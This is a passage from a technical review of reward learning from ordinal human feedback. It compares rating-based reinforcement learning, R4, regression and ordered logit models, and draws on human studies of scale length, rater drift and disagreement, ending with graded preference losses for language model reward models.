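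This model also fails when a feature affects only some levels, because its weights rise by the same amount from each level to the next. Only a softmax with free weights can represent such a feature. In the worked example of the softmax model, the weight for height rose by 1 from no pile to a crooked pile but did not change from a crooked pile to a neat one.

The adjacent-categories logit is a special case of a softmax with a constant feature, so a designer can fit both to the same scores and check which predicts new scores better. If the softmax isn't clearly better, the adjacent-categories logit's assumption of equal steps is probably reasonable. Unlike the generalised ordered logit, a softmax never produces negative probabilities. However, merging levels causes the same problem in the adjacent-categories logit as in any softmax.

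### Boundaries that follow the ratings

The models so far assign one quality to a whole trajectory, but many training algorithms need a reward for each step. White and colleagues' method, rating-based reinforcement learning, fits a neural network that predicts the reward at every step of a short clip. The clip's return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest in the rated data is 0 and the highest is 1.

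Boundaries b₀ = 0 to b_K = 1 divide this range into K classes, one per rating. For a clip with rescaled return r, the model's probability of rating i is

$$P(y = i) = \frac{e^{-k(r - b_i)(r - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} e^{-k(r - b_j)(r - b_{j+1})}}$$

where the lower-case k is a constant that stands for how consistent the labeller is. The product in the exponent is negative only if r lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains the return always gets the highest probability. With five equal classes, k = 30 and a return of 0.5, the calculation is as follows.

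| Rating | Range of returns | Product | Exponential of −30 × product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.01 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

Multiplying out the product gives a term r² for every class, which cancels. The comparison of two neighbouring ratings then simplifies to

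$$\ln \frac{P(y = i)}{P(y = i-1)} = k\,(b_{i+1} - b_{i-1})(r - b_i)$$

When all the classes have the same width, the model is an adjacent-categories logit. In the example, the log-odds between neighbouring classes change by 12 for each unit of return. When the widths differ, the change at each boundary is proportional to the combined width of the two classes that meet there, so the model separates narrow classes less sharply than wide ones.

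The probabilities in this method already reflect the order of the ratings, because they all depend on one return. For the clip in the table, the loss is 0.48 if the labeller gives a 2, 1.68 for a 3 and 5.28 for a 4. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that the loss ignores how close ratings are to each other, so that a 3 is no nearer to a 4 than to a 1. Their objection would apply if the method used a softmax with free weights.

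The constant k is a poor guide to how consistent the labeller is. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots, each with two and with six rating levels. The ratings came from the true reward and contained no errors, so a high value should have described them best. Yet k = 1 gave the highest return in four of the six cases, although the differences were often small compared with the uncertainty. With k = 1, the probabilities in the table would be 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18, which describes a labeller whose ratings barely depend on the clip. In practice, k seems to be a setting to tune for better training.

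Rose and colleagues also tested a formula that uses the squared distance between the return and the middle of each class. It gives exactly the same probabilities as the original when the classes are equally wide, but otherwise it can give a neighbouring class a higher probability than the class that contains the return. For example, if the boundary between two ratings is at 0.8, their middles are at 0.4 and 0.9, and the formula gives the upper rating the higher probability for every return above 0.65.

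### When most ratings become "good"

The method sorts the clips by predicted return and places the boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the labeller gave that rating, rather than learning the boundaries from the gradient of the loss. If a person rates ten clips and calls three "bad", five "ok" and two "good", the first boundary goes halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest returns and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. A class may include clips that received a different rating, but training adjusts the predicted returns so that the classes match the ratings. White and colleagues chose this rule because people use the ratings in very different proportions.

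The rule has a drawback when one rating dominates. Suppose the robot has improved, and the rated clips are now 5% "bad", 15% "ok" and 80% "good". If the rescaled returns are spread evenly, the boundaries move to 0.05 and 0.20. The "bad" and "ok" ranges are now so narrow that the model loses most of its ability to tell "bad" clips from "ok" ones. With k = 30, a clip in the middle of the "bad" range has only a 54% chance of a "bad" rating, compared with 97% when the three classes are equal in size.

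At the other end of the scale, any clip with a return above 0.4 has at least a 99.6% chance of a "good" rating. Further "good" ratings hardly change these returns, so the reward model learns almost nothing about which good attempts are best. White and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced ratings can harm the reward model and that longer training on the agent's own clips may therefore not help. They suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with pairwise preferences.

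The same problem occurs in reverse at the start of training, when a random policy produces mostly poor clips. Rose and colleagues blame this imbalance for the cases in which more rating levels made performance worse. The rescaling also lets one disastrous clip push the others into a narrow range. If that clip has a predicted return of 0 and all the others lie between 90 and 100, the others end up between 0.9 and 1.

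### Comparing ranks with ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method that needs no boundaries, called Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning (R4). R4 draws one trajectory at random from those with each rating, predicts each trajectory's return with the reward model, and ranks the predicted returns, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its rating. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. R4 repeats the draw 64 times for each update.

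An ordinary rank stays the same as a return changes, then jumps when that return passes another, so its gradient gives no direction for improvement. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks in the paper's example are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. Less smoothing brings the soft ranks closer to the ordinary ones.

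Drawing one trajectory per rating addresses the imbalance by giving rare ratings as much influence as common ones. However, if a person gives a certain rating only once, that trajectory appears in every draw, so a mistake in its rating affects every draw.

Kharyal and colleagues assume that ratings contain no errors, that the reward model can represent the labeller's true reward, and that soft ranks equal ordinary ranks. They prove that the reward functions that minimise the loss are then exactly those that give every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. The third assumption can be relaxed. With five ratings, the result still holds if every soft rank differs from the ordinary rank by less than 0.39, provided we count every reward function with a sufficiently small loss as a solution.

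They contrast this with rating-based reinforcement learning, whose loss pulls the returns in a class towards the middle of its range, so it can exclude the true reward. The ordered logit does the same, because for a level with thresholds on both sides, its likelihood for a single attempt is highest when the quality is exactly halfway between them. This is a defect if ratings are free of errors, as the theorem assumes. It matters less with noisy ratings, because similar attempts receive different scores and the fit has to balance them.

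The guarantee covers only the order of the levels. On a five-level scale, a reward function with returns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has zero loss, and so does one with returns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 400. The two can favour different policies when outcomes depend on chance, and the ratings don't determine which one R4 learns. An ordered logit does estimate the distances between levels, measured in units of the labeller's noise.

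Kharyal and colleagues also consider ratings with errors. The best soft rank for a trajectory is then its average rating, so R4 can still recover the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. This analysis ignores how errors affect which trajectories the algorithm draws together. In a test on a simulated double pendulum, they moved a share of the ratings up or down by one level at random. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as rating-based reinforcement learning did with 10%. Errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a rating favor R4 because they mostly don't change the average ratings.

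### How well R4 performs

In the cleanest comparison, R4 and rating-based reinforcement learning used the same fixed set of trajectories, with equal numbers at each rating. A program assigned the ratings from the true reward, and each result is an average over five runs. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, R4 reached a return of 3,638, compared with 1,746 for rating-based reinforcement learning. R4 also scored higher on a reaching task (−19.9 compared with −39.1) and on the double pendulum (9,212 compared with 8,486). The double pendulum difference could easily be due to chance, but R4 learned faster on that task.

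In a second experiment, the agents received feedback while they trained on six simulated locomotion tasks, where a perfect return is about 1,000. Kharyal and colleagues added PEBBLE, SURF and QPA to the comparison, three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. Every method received the same number of judgements, but a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the preferences, because each one compares two clips.

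| Task | R4 | Rating-based reinforcement learning | Best preference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 has the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the evidence is weaker than Kharyal and colleagues suggest. They report significantly higher final returns than all four other methods in four tasks, and significantly faster learning in three. Their table of p-values supports the claim about speed only for the standing humanoid. The p-values for final returns also look too small. For the walking Walker, they report a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between R4 and QPA, but the same test gives about 0.38 when calculated from the printed means and standard deviations with five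 runs per method. They may have treated several episodes from one run as independent. With five runs per method, only the humanoid result remains significant against all four other methods.

Rating-based reinforcement learning also did unusually badly here. Rose and colleagues report that it reached returns of 839 to 931 on a Walker task, using a different training algorithm and 1,000 ratings, so some of the gap in the table may come from the setup. R4 had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips, but these probably explain little of the gap, because R4 did about as well without them in two of three tasks.

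The simulated labeller was more precise than a person could be. People can typically distinguish about seven levels of a single quality, but for the walking Walker it used 16 levels for the first 40 ratings and ten after that. Kharyal and colleagues therefore collected ratings from eight participants, who each gave 100 ratings per task and chose how many levels to use. Their choices ranged from four to 12 levels, and some participants gave certain ratings only once. With these ratings, R4 averaged −27.7 on the reaching task and 1,410 on a hopping task, compared with −44.6 and 724 for rating-based reinforcement learning. Participants rated the workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody did the task with yes/no labels for comparison.

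A reward model that ranks trajectories more accurately doesn't always train a better agent. On the running Cheetah, the agreement between the reward model's ranking and the true ranking was 0.88 for PEBBLE and 0.60 for R4, where 1 is perfect agreement. But PEBBLE's agent had a final return of 464, compared with 748 for R4's.

### Regression on the score

The simplest way to use the order is to treat the score as a measurement and fit the model by squared error, as Metz and colleagues did. With seven features, the model has seven weights and a constant.

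Regression adjusts its prediction in proportion to the score minus the expected score, which is also how the all-threshold loss and the adjacent-categories logit adjust the quality. But in these ordered models, the expected score is an S-shaped function of quality that levels off at the lowest and highest scores, whereas in regression it is a straight line that continues past both ends of the scale.

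Linear regression underestimates differences in quality when many attempts reach the top level. Suppose eight attempts have true qualities of 0 to 7, but the scale stops at 4, so the scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by only 0.6 per unit of quality instead of 1. If the model uses a single feature, its predictions still rank the attempts correctly. If it uses several, regression gives too little weight to any feature that varies mainly among the best attempts, such as the neatness of a finished pile. An ordered logit avoids this problem because its top level includes all qualities above a threshold, with no upper limit.

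Regression also fixes the distances between levels before training. Wu and colleagues first convert the ratings with a logarithm, so going from 1 to 2 raises the target more than going from 4 to 5. They did this to make training more stable, and the resulting distances may not match how far apart the labeller thinks the levels are.

Wu and colleagues combine this regression with the loss of rating-based reinforcement learning and have the algorithm learn the weight of each. They tested the combination on six simulated tasks with two to six levels and 2,000 computer-generated ratings, averaging over ten runs. It consistently beat rating-based reinforcement learning. Regression alone sometimes matched the combination or did marginally better, but its results varied more across tasks and numbers of levels. Since the ratings had no human errors, the experiment can't show which loss works best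 when ratings contain them.

If the designer wants to maximise the average score, regression has an advantage because it estimates that average directly. A flexible enough regression model of whole trajectories would learn the same expected score that Elahi and colleagues calculate from their softmax probabilities. The ordered models are more useful when the distances between levels are unknown or when the designer wants to combine scores from different scales.

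The parameter counts in the table assume seven features, six levels and a quality or reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

| Model | Assumption about the labeller | Parameters | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Each score has its own relationship to the features | 42, of which 35 can be determined | Ignores the order and needs more data for rare levels |
| Ordered logit | One noisy impression and fixed thresholds | 12 | Features that affect only some levels |
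| Adjacent-categories logit | One quality decides between neighbouring scores | 12 | Features that affect only some levels; merging levels |
| Rating-based reinforcement learning | As above, with boundaries that match the share of each rating | 7, plus k set by hand | Blurs rare ratings and learns little within common ones |
| R4 | A higher rating always means a better trajectory | 7 | Leaves the distances between levels open |
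| Regression on the score | Equal steps between levels and no ceiling | 8 | Underrates features that matter mainly near the top |

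## What happens when people are asked for finer scores?

People given a longer scale may not record the same impression more exactly, although ordered models assume that they do. With eleven levels instead of two, they may guess between neighbouring scores, change their standard as they go, or each use the numbers differently. In the most direct test, *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed two groups of people the same robot and asked one group for yes/no labels and the other for scores.

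### The same hundred clips, twice

The robot had to move its arm to a green button and press it. Yu and colleagues filmed it following a partly trained policy and cut six attempts, three of them successful, into 100 three-second clips, each showing one movement. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After each clip, 45 of them clicked "good" or "bad" and the other 45 picked a number from 0 to 10. The scale started at 0 because negative numbers would have shown people where "bad" begins.

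Participants judged a hundred clips, then judged the same hundred again, which gives a direct measure of how consistently each person judged them. Nobody told them the clips would repeat, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

People repeated their yes/no label 76.3% of the time on average, but their exact score only 25.2% of the time. Agreement on scores rises to 58.2% if differences of one point count as a match, and to 77.7% if differences of up to two points do. That 77.7% is not significantly different from the 76.3% for yes/no labels, so Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as binary labels once small mismatches are allowed.

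Scores took hardly any longer to give than binary labels. The whole study lasted 29 minutes and 22 seconds on average with binary labels and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores, a difference of 0.17 seconds per clip. These totals are a crude measure of effort because they include reading the instructions and any breaks. Still, the study took only 2% longer with scores, and a well-placed five-level score would be worthwhile even if it added far more time than that.

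### Is a tolerance of two points fair?

If scores within two points of each other count as a match, a first score of 5 matches any second score from 3 to 7, which is five of the eleven levels. Someone who clicked at random, with every score equally likely, would agree with themselves 40.5% of the time (49 of the 121 possible pairs). For binary labels, chance agreement is 50% if half the labels are "good" and 58% if 70% are.

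A standard correction divides the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. If all answers are equally common, the result is 0.53 for binary labels, 0.18 for exact scores, 0.44 for scores within one point and 0.63 for scores within two points. By this measure, agreement within two points is slightly higher than agreement on binary labels, even after accounting for the wide tolerance.

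But people rarely use a whole scale evenly. Suppose a labeller gives only scores from 5 to 9, each equally often. Chance agreement is then 20% for exact matches and 76% within two points, so the observed 77.7% would be almost no better than guessing. Whether the agreement is better than chance depends on how each person spread their scores, which can't be determined from the averages.

Another approach avoids the choice of tolerance. Assume that each judgement reflects an impression with a normal distribution, and that a binary label records whether the impression is above average. If ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second impressions of the same clips, the two labels agree with probability

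$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An agreement of 76.3% implies a correlation of about 0.74. The last row of the table estimates how often scores would match if the impressions behind them were equally consistent. This depends on how widely the scores vary. The estimate assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 points and ignores the ends of the scale.

| | Yes/no | Exact score | Within one point | Within two points |
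|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 76.3% | 25.2% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Chance, all answers equally common | 50% | 9% | 26% | 40% |
| Chance, only five neighbouring scores in use | – | 20% | 52% | 76% |
| Impressions as consistent as those behind the binary labels | 76.3% | 21% | 58% | 83% |

The observed scores fit this prediction fairly well, although people repeated their exact score more often than predicted and also made more large jumps. The exact match rate of 25% may therefore be low only because the scale is fine-grained. However, if the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, equally consistent people would repeat their scores to within one point 69% of the time, and the observed 58% would mean that the longer scale made people less consistent.

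The tolerance also ignores whether a change in score crosses the line between good and bad. A 4 followed by a 6 counts as agreement, even though the person may have changed their mind about whether the robot did well. Yu and colleagues do not report how often this happened, though splitting each person's scores at a fixed point and comparing the two sessions would show it.

### What survey research says about scale length

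Researchers who design questionnaires usually judge a scale by how well people's first and second answers to the same questions correlate, rather than by how often they match exactly. Correlation penalises near misses much less. If all of a person's second answers are one point higher than their first, for example, none of them match but the correlation is perfect. Longer scales tend to have higher correlations than short ones, up to a certain length.

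In *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales* (2000), the psychologists Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales of every length from 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four levels did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to tell respondents apart. The measures improved up to about seven levels. With more than ten levels, people's answers tended to be less consistent when they repeated the questionnaire.

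The respondents liked the ten-level scale best, closely followed by the seven- and nine-level scales. They found the shortest scales quick to use but poor for expressing what they felt. Binary labels might therefore save a labelling project a little time but annoy its labellers.

The marketing researcher Eli Cox had reached a similar view in a 1980 review, *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale*. He concluded that no single number of levels suits every purpose, but that two or three are generally too few and more than nine add little. This range is consistent with both the limits on absolute judgement that Miller reviewed and the Fisher information calculation.

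Verbal labels can help raters use the levels more consistently. Jon Krosnick's 1999 review *Survey Research* reports that data are better when every point on a scale has a verbal label than when only some do. Labeling every point becomes harder as the scale grows. White and colleagues observe that, for robots, a rater can easily attach a physical meaning to each level when there are few levels but not when there are many.

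For book stacking, a designer could define a score of 1 as "at least two books stacked" and 2 as "all four stacked, but the pile toppled". Definitions like these tie each score to something that happened in the episode, so two labellers, or one labeller on two days, are less likely to score the same episode differently. They also limit the number of levels to how many distinctions someone can describe.

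Questionnaire results may not fully apply to robot training. A diner who rates a restaurant has a fairly settled opinion and answers a few dozen questions, whereas participants in the button study made 200 quick judgements of a robot arm moving a few centimetres.

### Standards that move

Since the two sessions showed identical clips, any change in a person's average must have come from the person. Yu and colleagues counted a change as a bias if it exceeded 5% of the scale's range, which is 0.5 points for scores and 0.05 for binary labels. They found a bias in 74 of the 90 participants.

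| Average in the second session | Binary labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 23 | 25 |
| Lower | 10 | 16 |
| Within 5% of the range | 12 | 4 |

Some of these changes are noise. A person who reverses about 24 of 100 binary labels in random directions has roughly a 30% chance of crossing the threshold even if their standard hasn't changed. Random reversals would therefore account for about 14 of the 33 binary labellers who crossed it. For scores, random errors of the observed size would move fewer than one person in twenty across the threshold, so nearly all of the 41 shifts must reflect real changes in standard.

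After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a significant difference between the sessions for 15 of the binary labellers and 27 of the people who gave scores. They take this as evidence that scores are less stable, but it could also mean that scores make the same instability easier to detect. If two people's standards drift equally, a test will detect the drift more easily in 100 scores than in 100 binary labels, because each score contains more information about the person's impression.

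Drift harms binary labels too. A labeller who becomes slightly stricter may give a clip a 5 instead of a 6, which is a small error. On a yes/no scale, most clips keep their label, but those near the threshold change from yes to no.

In the virtual dog experiment, ratings depended on the dog's earlier behaviour, but the robot's ratings changed even though it did exactly the same things in both sessions. White and colleagues expect attention and fatigue to make ratings inconsistent too, though they did not measure this.

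One way to handle drift is to let people revise the scale. Kharyal and colleagues allowed participants to add a level below the lowest one if a worse clip appeared, such as a −1 on a scale that started at 0. This keeps earlier ratings valid, because nobody has to fit a new kind of failure into an old level. Adding levels doesn't help if a person's idea of a 3 changes without their noticing.

### Raters who disagree with each other

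All participants in the button study watched the same clips, so people with the same standard should have given a similar mix of answers. Yu and colleagues compared each participant with the 44 others in the same group. On average, a participant's mix of answers differed significantly from that of 58% of the others for binary labels and 84% for scores. Here too, a given difference is easier to detect in finer data, so the gap between the percentages overstates how much more people disagree when they give scores.

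The disagreement matters most when a project pools its labels. Suppose one labeller gives a crooked pile of books a 7 and a neat one a 9, while another gives them a 3 and a 5. They agree about which is better and by how much, but a reward model that treats the scores as one person's would learn that a crooked pile scored by the first labeller is better than a neat pile scored by the second.

Kharyal and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate reward model to each participant's ratings. Their participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true return, which a simulated rater would never do. Some of this variation is error, but some may reflect goals that the official reward leaves out. For example, the instructions for the reaching task described slow, controlled movement as better than fast, unstable movement.

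Fitting a separate model for each rater uses the labels inefficiently, because nothing learned from one rater helps with another. As a compromise, an ordered logit can use one measure of quality for all raters but give each rater their own thresholds. In the example above, the second labeller's thresholds would be higher. This assumes that raters differ in strictness and not in what they value.

### Turning raw scores into something useful

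Consistency matters only if it leads to better training, so Yu and colleagues also checked how well each person's answers tracked the quantities that three training methods try to estimate. These were an action's value as a share of the total value of all available actions (TAMER), how much better the action was than the policy's average (COACH), and the action's rank among the alternatives (policy shaping). They found no significant difference between scores and binary labels on any of the three, with p-values from 0.75 to 0.97.

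This doesn't show that the two scales are equally informative. Suppose people's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value of an action. If both are normally distributed, splitting the impressions into two equal groups lowers the rank correlation to 0.40, while eleven levels keep it at about 0.48. A study with 45 people in each group could miss a gap of that size if people differ a lot.

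Finer scores also had little to add in this task. Each clip showed a single movement, and the robot's programmed reward for most movements was either about +0.45, for going towards the button, or about −0.45, for going away from it, so two labels could capture most of the variation. Finer scores would add more if people rated whole episodes, which can include near misses and partial successes.

To make better use of the scores, Yu and colleagues developed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It assumes that each person's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't, and works out the groups as scores arrive.

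The filter puts each of the first 20 scores in the positive group if it is above the average of those 20, and in the negative group otherwise. It then adds each later score to whichever group makes the distance between the two larger. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When the groups don't overlap, this equals the difference between their averages.

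A generous labeller might have a positive group of 9, 10 and 10 and a negative group of 6, 7 and 7. The filter treats a new score of 8 as negative because adding it to the negative group would leave the two groups' averages 2.67 points apart, compared with 2.58 if it were added to the positive group. A fixed cut at 5 would have classed all seven scores as positive. If a new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the filter also moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group, unless the new score is itself one of these extremes.

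The filter then gives each score a weight. A score further from the opposite group than its own group's average gets a weight of

$$1 + a + b$$

where a is the share of its own group that lies between the two averages and b is the share between its own group's average and the score. If a is 0.5, the weight is 1.5 for a score just beyond the group's average and approaches 2 for an extreme one.

For a score on the other side of its group's average, the published formula is 1 − a + b. This gives a weight of 0.5 just inside the average, rising to 1 as the score approaches the opposite group, so doubtful scores count for more than typical ones. The signs may have been swapped by mistake. With 1 + a − b, the weight would fall smoothly from 1.5 to 1, which fits the stated purpose of measuring confidence. The training signal is the weight, made positive or negative according to the group.

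### Did the finer scores train a better robot?

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, with possible returns from −50 to 14. They compared STEADY with binary labels and with three simpler treatments of the scores. TAMER works poorly without negative feedback, so they subtracted 5 from the raw scores.

| Training signal | Average return compared with binary labels |
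|---|---|
| Scores filtered by STEADY | +4.22 |
| Binary labels | 0 |
| Scores cut at 5 into good and bad | −0.77 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | −0.90 |
| Scores cut at the average of recent scores | −1.85 |

STEADY's advantage over each of the other four is statistically significant. The three negative figures are derived from the published gaps, and Yu and colleagues report no direct tests of them, so the safest conclusion is that, without the filter, scores gave no gain over binary labels.

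The moving-average treatment probably did worst because it marks good behaviour as bad whenever the robot has a good run. The clips appeared in order, so a successful attempt produced a series of high scores, and those slightly below the recent average became negative labels. The cut at 5 has the opposite fault of not adjusting for how generous or strict a labeller is.

The cut at 5 also gives some evidence on whether people answer a yes/no question by mentally merging the levels of a longer scale. Agents trained on labels made by merging scores did slightly worse than agents trained on labels people gave directly. But the two sets of labels came from different people, and 5 may have been the wrong place to cut.

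It is unclear why STEADY worked. It changes both the good/bad label and the strength of the signal, and the experiment didn't test either change alone. If most of the benefit came from sorting scores according to each person's habits, the filter would mainly be fixing a problem that binary labels don't have. If it came from changing the signal's strength, the scores must have conveyed useful degrees of quality. Yu and colleagues also tested the filter on the same participants' data they used to develop it, so the gain could be smaller with a different group of labellers.

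### From two levels to eight

The button study compares two levels with eleven and tests none in between. White and colleagues tried each number of levels from two to eight on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. One author gave all the ratings, and the team trained three agents for each number of levels. Three to seven levels led to better performance than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that too many levels are hard to use consistently.

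The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If the number of levels had made no difference, two and eight would still have been the two worst of the seven options by chance one time in 21. The rater also knew what the experiment was about and may have become better or worse at rating as it went on.

Human inconsistency may not explain the poor result with eight levels, either. In White and colleagues' simulations, where the ratings contained no errors, extra levels improved results on Walker but worsened them on Quadruped. When Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of levels for a simulated reaching arm, the performance of White and colleagues' method depended strongly on the number, while R4, Kharyal and colleagues' own method, performed about the same throughout. The best number of levels for one algorithm is therefore weak evidence of how many levels a person can handle.

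Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose how many levels to use, with a minimum of two, and gave scales of 0–1 and 0–9 as examples. Every participant used more than two levels, and the average was 6.2 for the reaching arm and 6.6 for a hopping robot. The instructions for the hopping robot described only four kinds of behaviour, from falling over at once to several hops in a row, so people added distinctions of their own.

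Seven of the eight participants gave a branch of computing as their area of expertise, and three of those worked on reinforcement learning, so they were not typical crowdworkers. They could practise first, replay each clip and skip any they felt unsure about. The clips of the hopping robot lasted up to 200 steps, because Kharyal and colleagues found 50 steps too short to judge it. A fine scale may need this kind of care, and a project that pays people to click through clips of one or two seconds may not get scores of the same quality.

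None of these experiments had comparable groups of people score the same episodes on scales of, for example, two, five and ten levels, and then trained agents on the scores. There appears to be no such study in the reward learning literature, where even basic tests with people are uncommon. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review finding that fewer than half of the preference-learning methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on anyone other than their authors.

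### Rating one clip or comparing two

White and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people who had no experience of the simulated robots. Their method is designed for ratings with many levels, but the ratings in this study had only two, "good" and "bad". The study therefore compares absolute feedback (binary labels) with relative feedback (pairwise preferences), and doesn't test whether finer scales help.

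Each participant taught one of three robots, spending 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order with a ten-minute break between them. Seven people taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a swimming robot to move forward and six taught a hopping robot to do a backflip. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

Participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute, so a rating took about 4.3 seconds and a preference 6.9. Because each preference involves two clips, people spent less time per clip when comparing (3.4 seconds) than when rating. For Cheetah, preferences took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because many pairs looked almost the same.

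With equal time, the agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. One participant's ratings for Cheetah produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while most others ended above 20. White and colleagues therefore also show results for the three best participants for each robot, and among these, the agents trained on ratings consistently did better. That comparison is weaker evidence, because picking the best results after the fact can create a false advantage. The backflip has no official reward, so the researchers compared videos of the best agents and judged that ratings had produced the more convincing flip.

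In the questionnaires, participants described comparing clips as more demanding and more discouraging than rating them. They felt more successful when rating, but liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparing clips because it was more of a challenge. The ratings offered only a choice between "good" and "bad", and people might find an eight-level scale as tiring as a comparison.

### Ten levels without people

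Simulations can compare types of feedback on a scale that would be too expensive with human labellers. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues used a program to supply all the feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise preferences. The experiments covered ten environments, including running robots and simulated driving, with 10,000 items of each type of feedback. Ratings and the other types often matched or beat preferences, but the best type varied from task to task.

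Reducing the number of labels hurt learning from ratings more than learning from preferences. Metz and colleagues point out that the setup may explain part of this difference. The program had set the boundaries between ratings using the full dataset, so a small sample of those ratings isn't the same as a small set collected from scratch. The simulation also left out pairs of clips with nearly equal returns, the comparisons that slowed people down most in White and colleagues' study.

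Metz and colleagues added random errors to each type of feedback to test how robust it was. As the errors grew, reward models fitted to ratings and preferences moved away from the true reward more than models fitted to descriptions of groups of similar states. But a reward model's closeness to the true reward did not predict well how the agent performed, and moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's performance.

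If errors are random, the agreement rates in the button study correspond to an error of about 1 to 1.5 points per score. That is close to the lowest noise level in these simulations, a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale. Random error of that size may therefore be a smaller problem than shifts in people's standards and differences between people, which the simulations leave out. Metz and colleagues did not vary the length of the scale, and they call for experiments with people to make the simulated errors more realistic.

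## Do graded preferences improve reward models for language models?

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. Many also ask how much better the preferred answer is, which makes the judgement a graded preference. But they often train the reward model only on which answer people preferred.

### How developers collect strength and then drop it

For Llama 3, Meta had labellers rate how strongly they preferred one response to another on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that training treated the top two levels as the same and discarded comparisons rated at the lower two. They argue that this wastes the labellers' time and the information in close pairs.

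The dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much such a rule can discard. Three to five people judged most pairs of answers, and each chose the better answer and rated it slightly better, better or much better. After averaging, 22% of the pairs showed no preference, 33% a slight one and 45% a stronger one. The Llama 3 rule would drop the first two groups, which make up more than half of the pairs.

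*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes five well-known projects from 2020 to 2024 in which labellers answered on finer scales, but training reduced their answers to two or three values. Llama 2 is a partial exception, because its developers also tried a loss that depends on how strong each preference was. Newer datasets still record preference strength. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, uses a scale from −3 to 3.

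One reason to drop weak preferences is that people often disagree about them. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. It was 0.489 for the raw answers. They then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair, and removed the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, as well as pairs with no overall preference. Kappa rose to 0.878, but part of that rise comes from the selection, because leaving out whoever disagrees most would raise agreement even among people who answered at random.

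Filtering can also change which prompts remain. When Meta selected code examples for Llama 3, it first kept only those that an earlier version of the model had rated both correct and well written. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Dropping close comparisons could have a similar effect if close pairs are more common for some kinds of prompt.

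### Four ways to use the strength

Suppose a reward model rates the preferred answer 2 and the other answer 1, so the gap s is 1. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −ln F(s), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as before. The loss is 0.31, and it pushes the ratings apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, whether the labeller chose "slightly better" or "much better".

*Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin m from the gap, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

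$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln F(s - m)$$

With margins of 1, 2 and 3 for the three strengths of preference, a label of "better" gives a loss of −ln F(−1), or 1.31, when the reward gap is 1. Without a margin, the loss at that gap is 0.31. With the margin, the model has to widen the gap to 3 to reach the same loss.

Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the strength:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln F(s)$$

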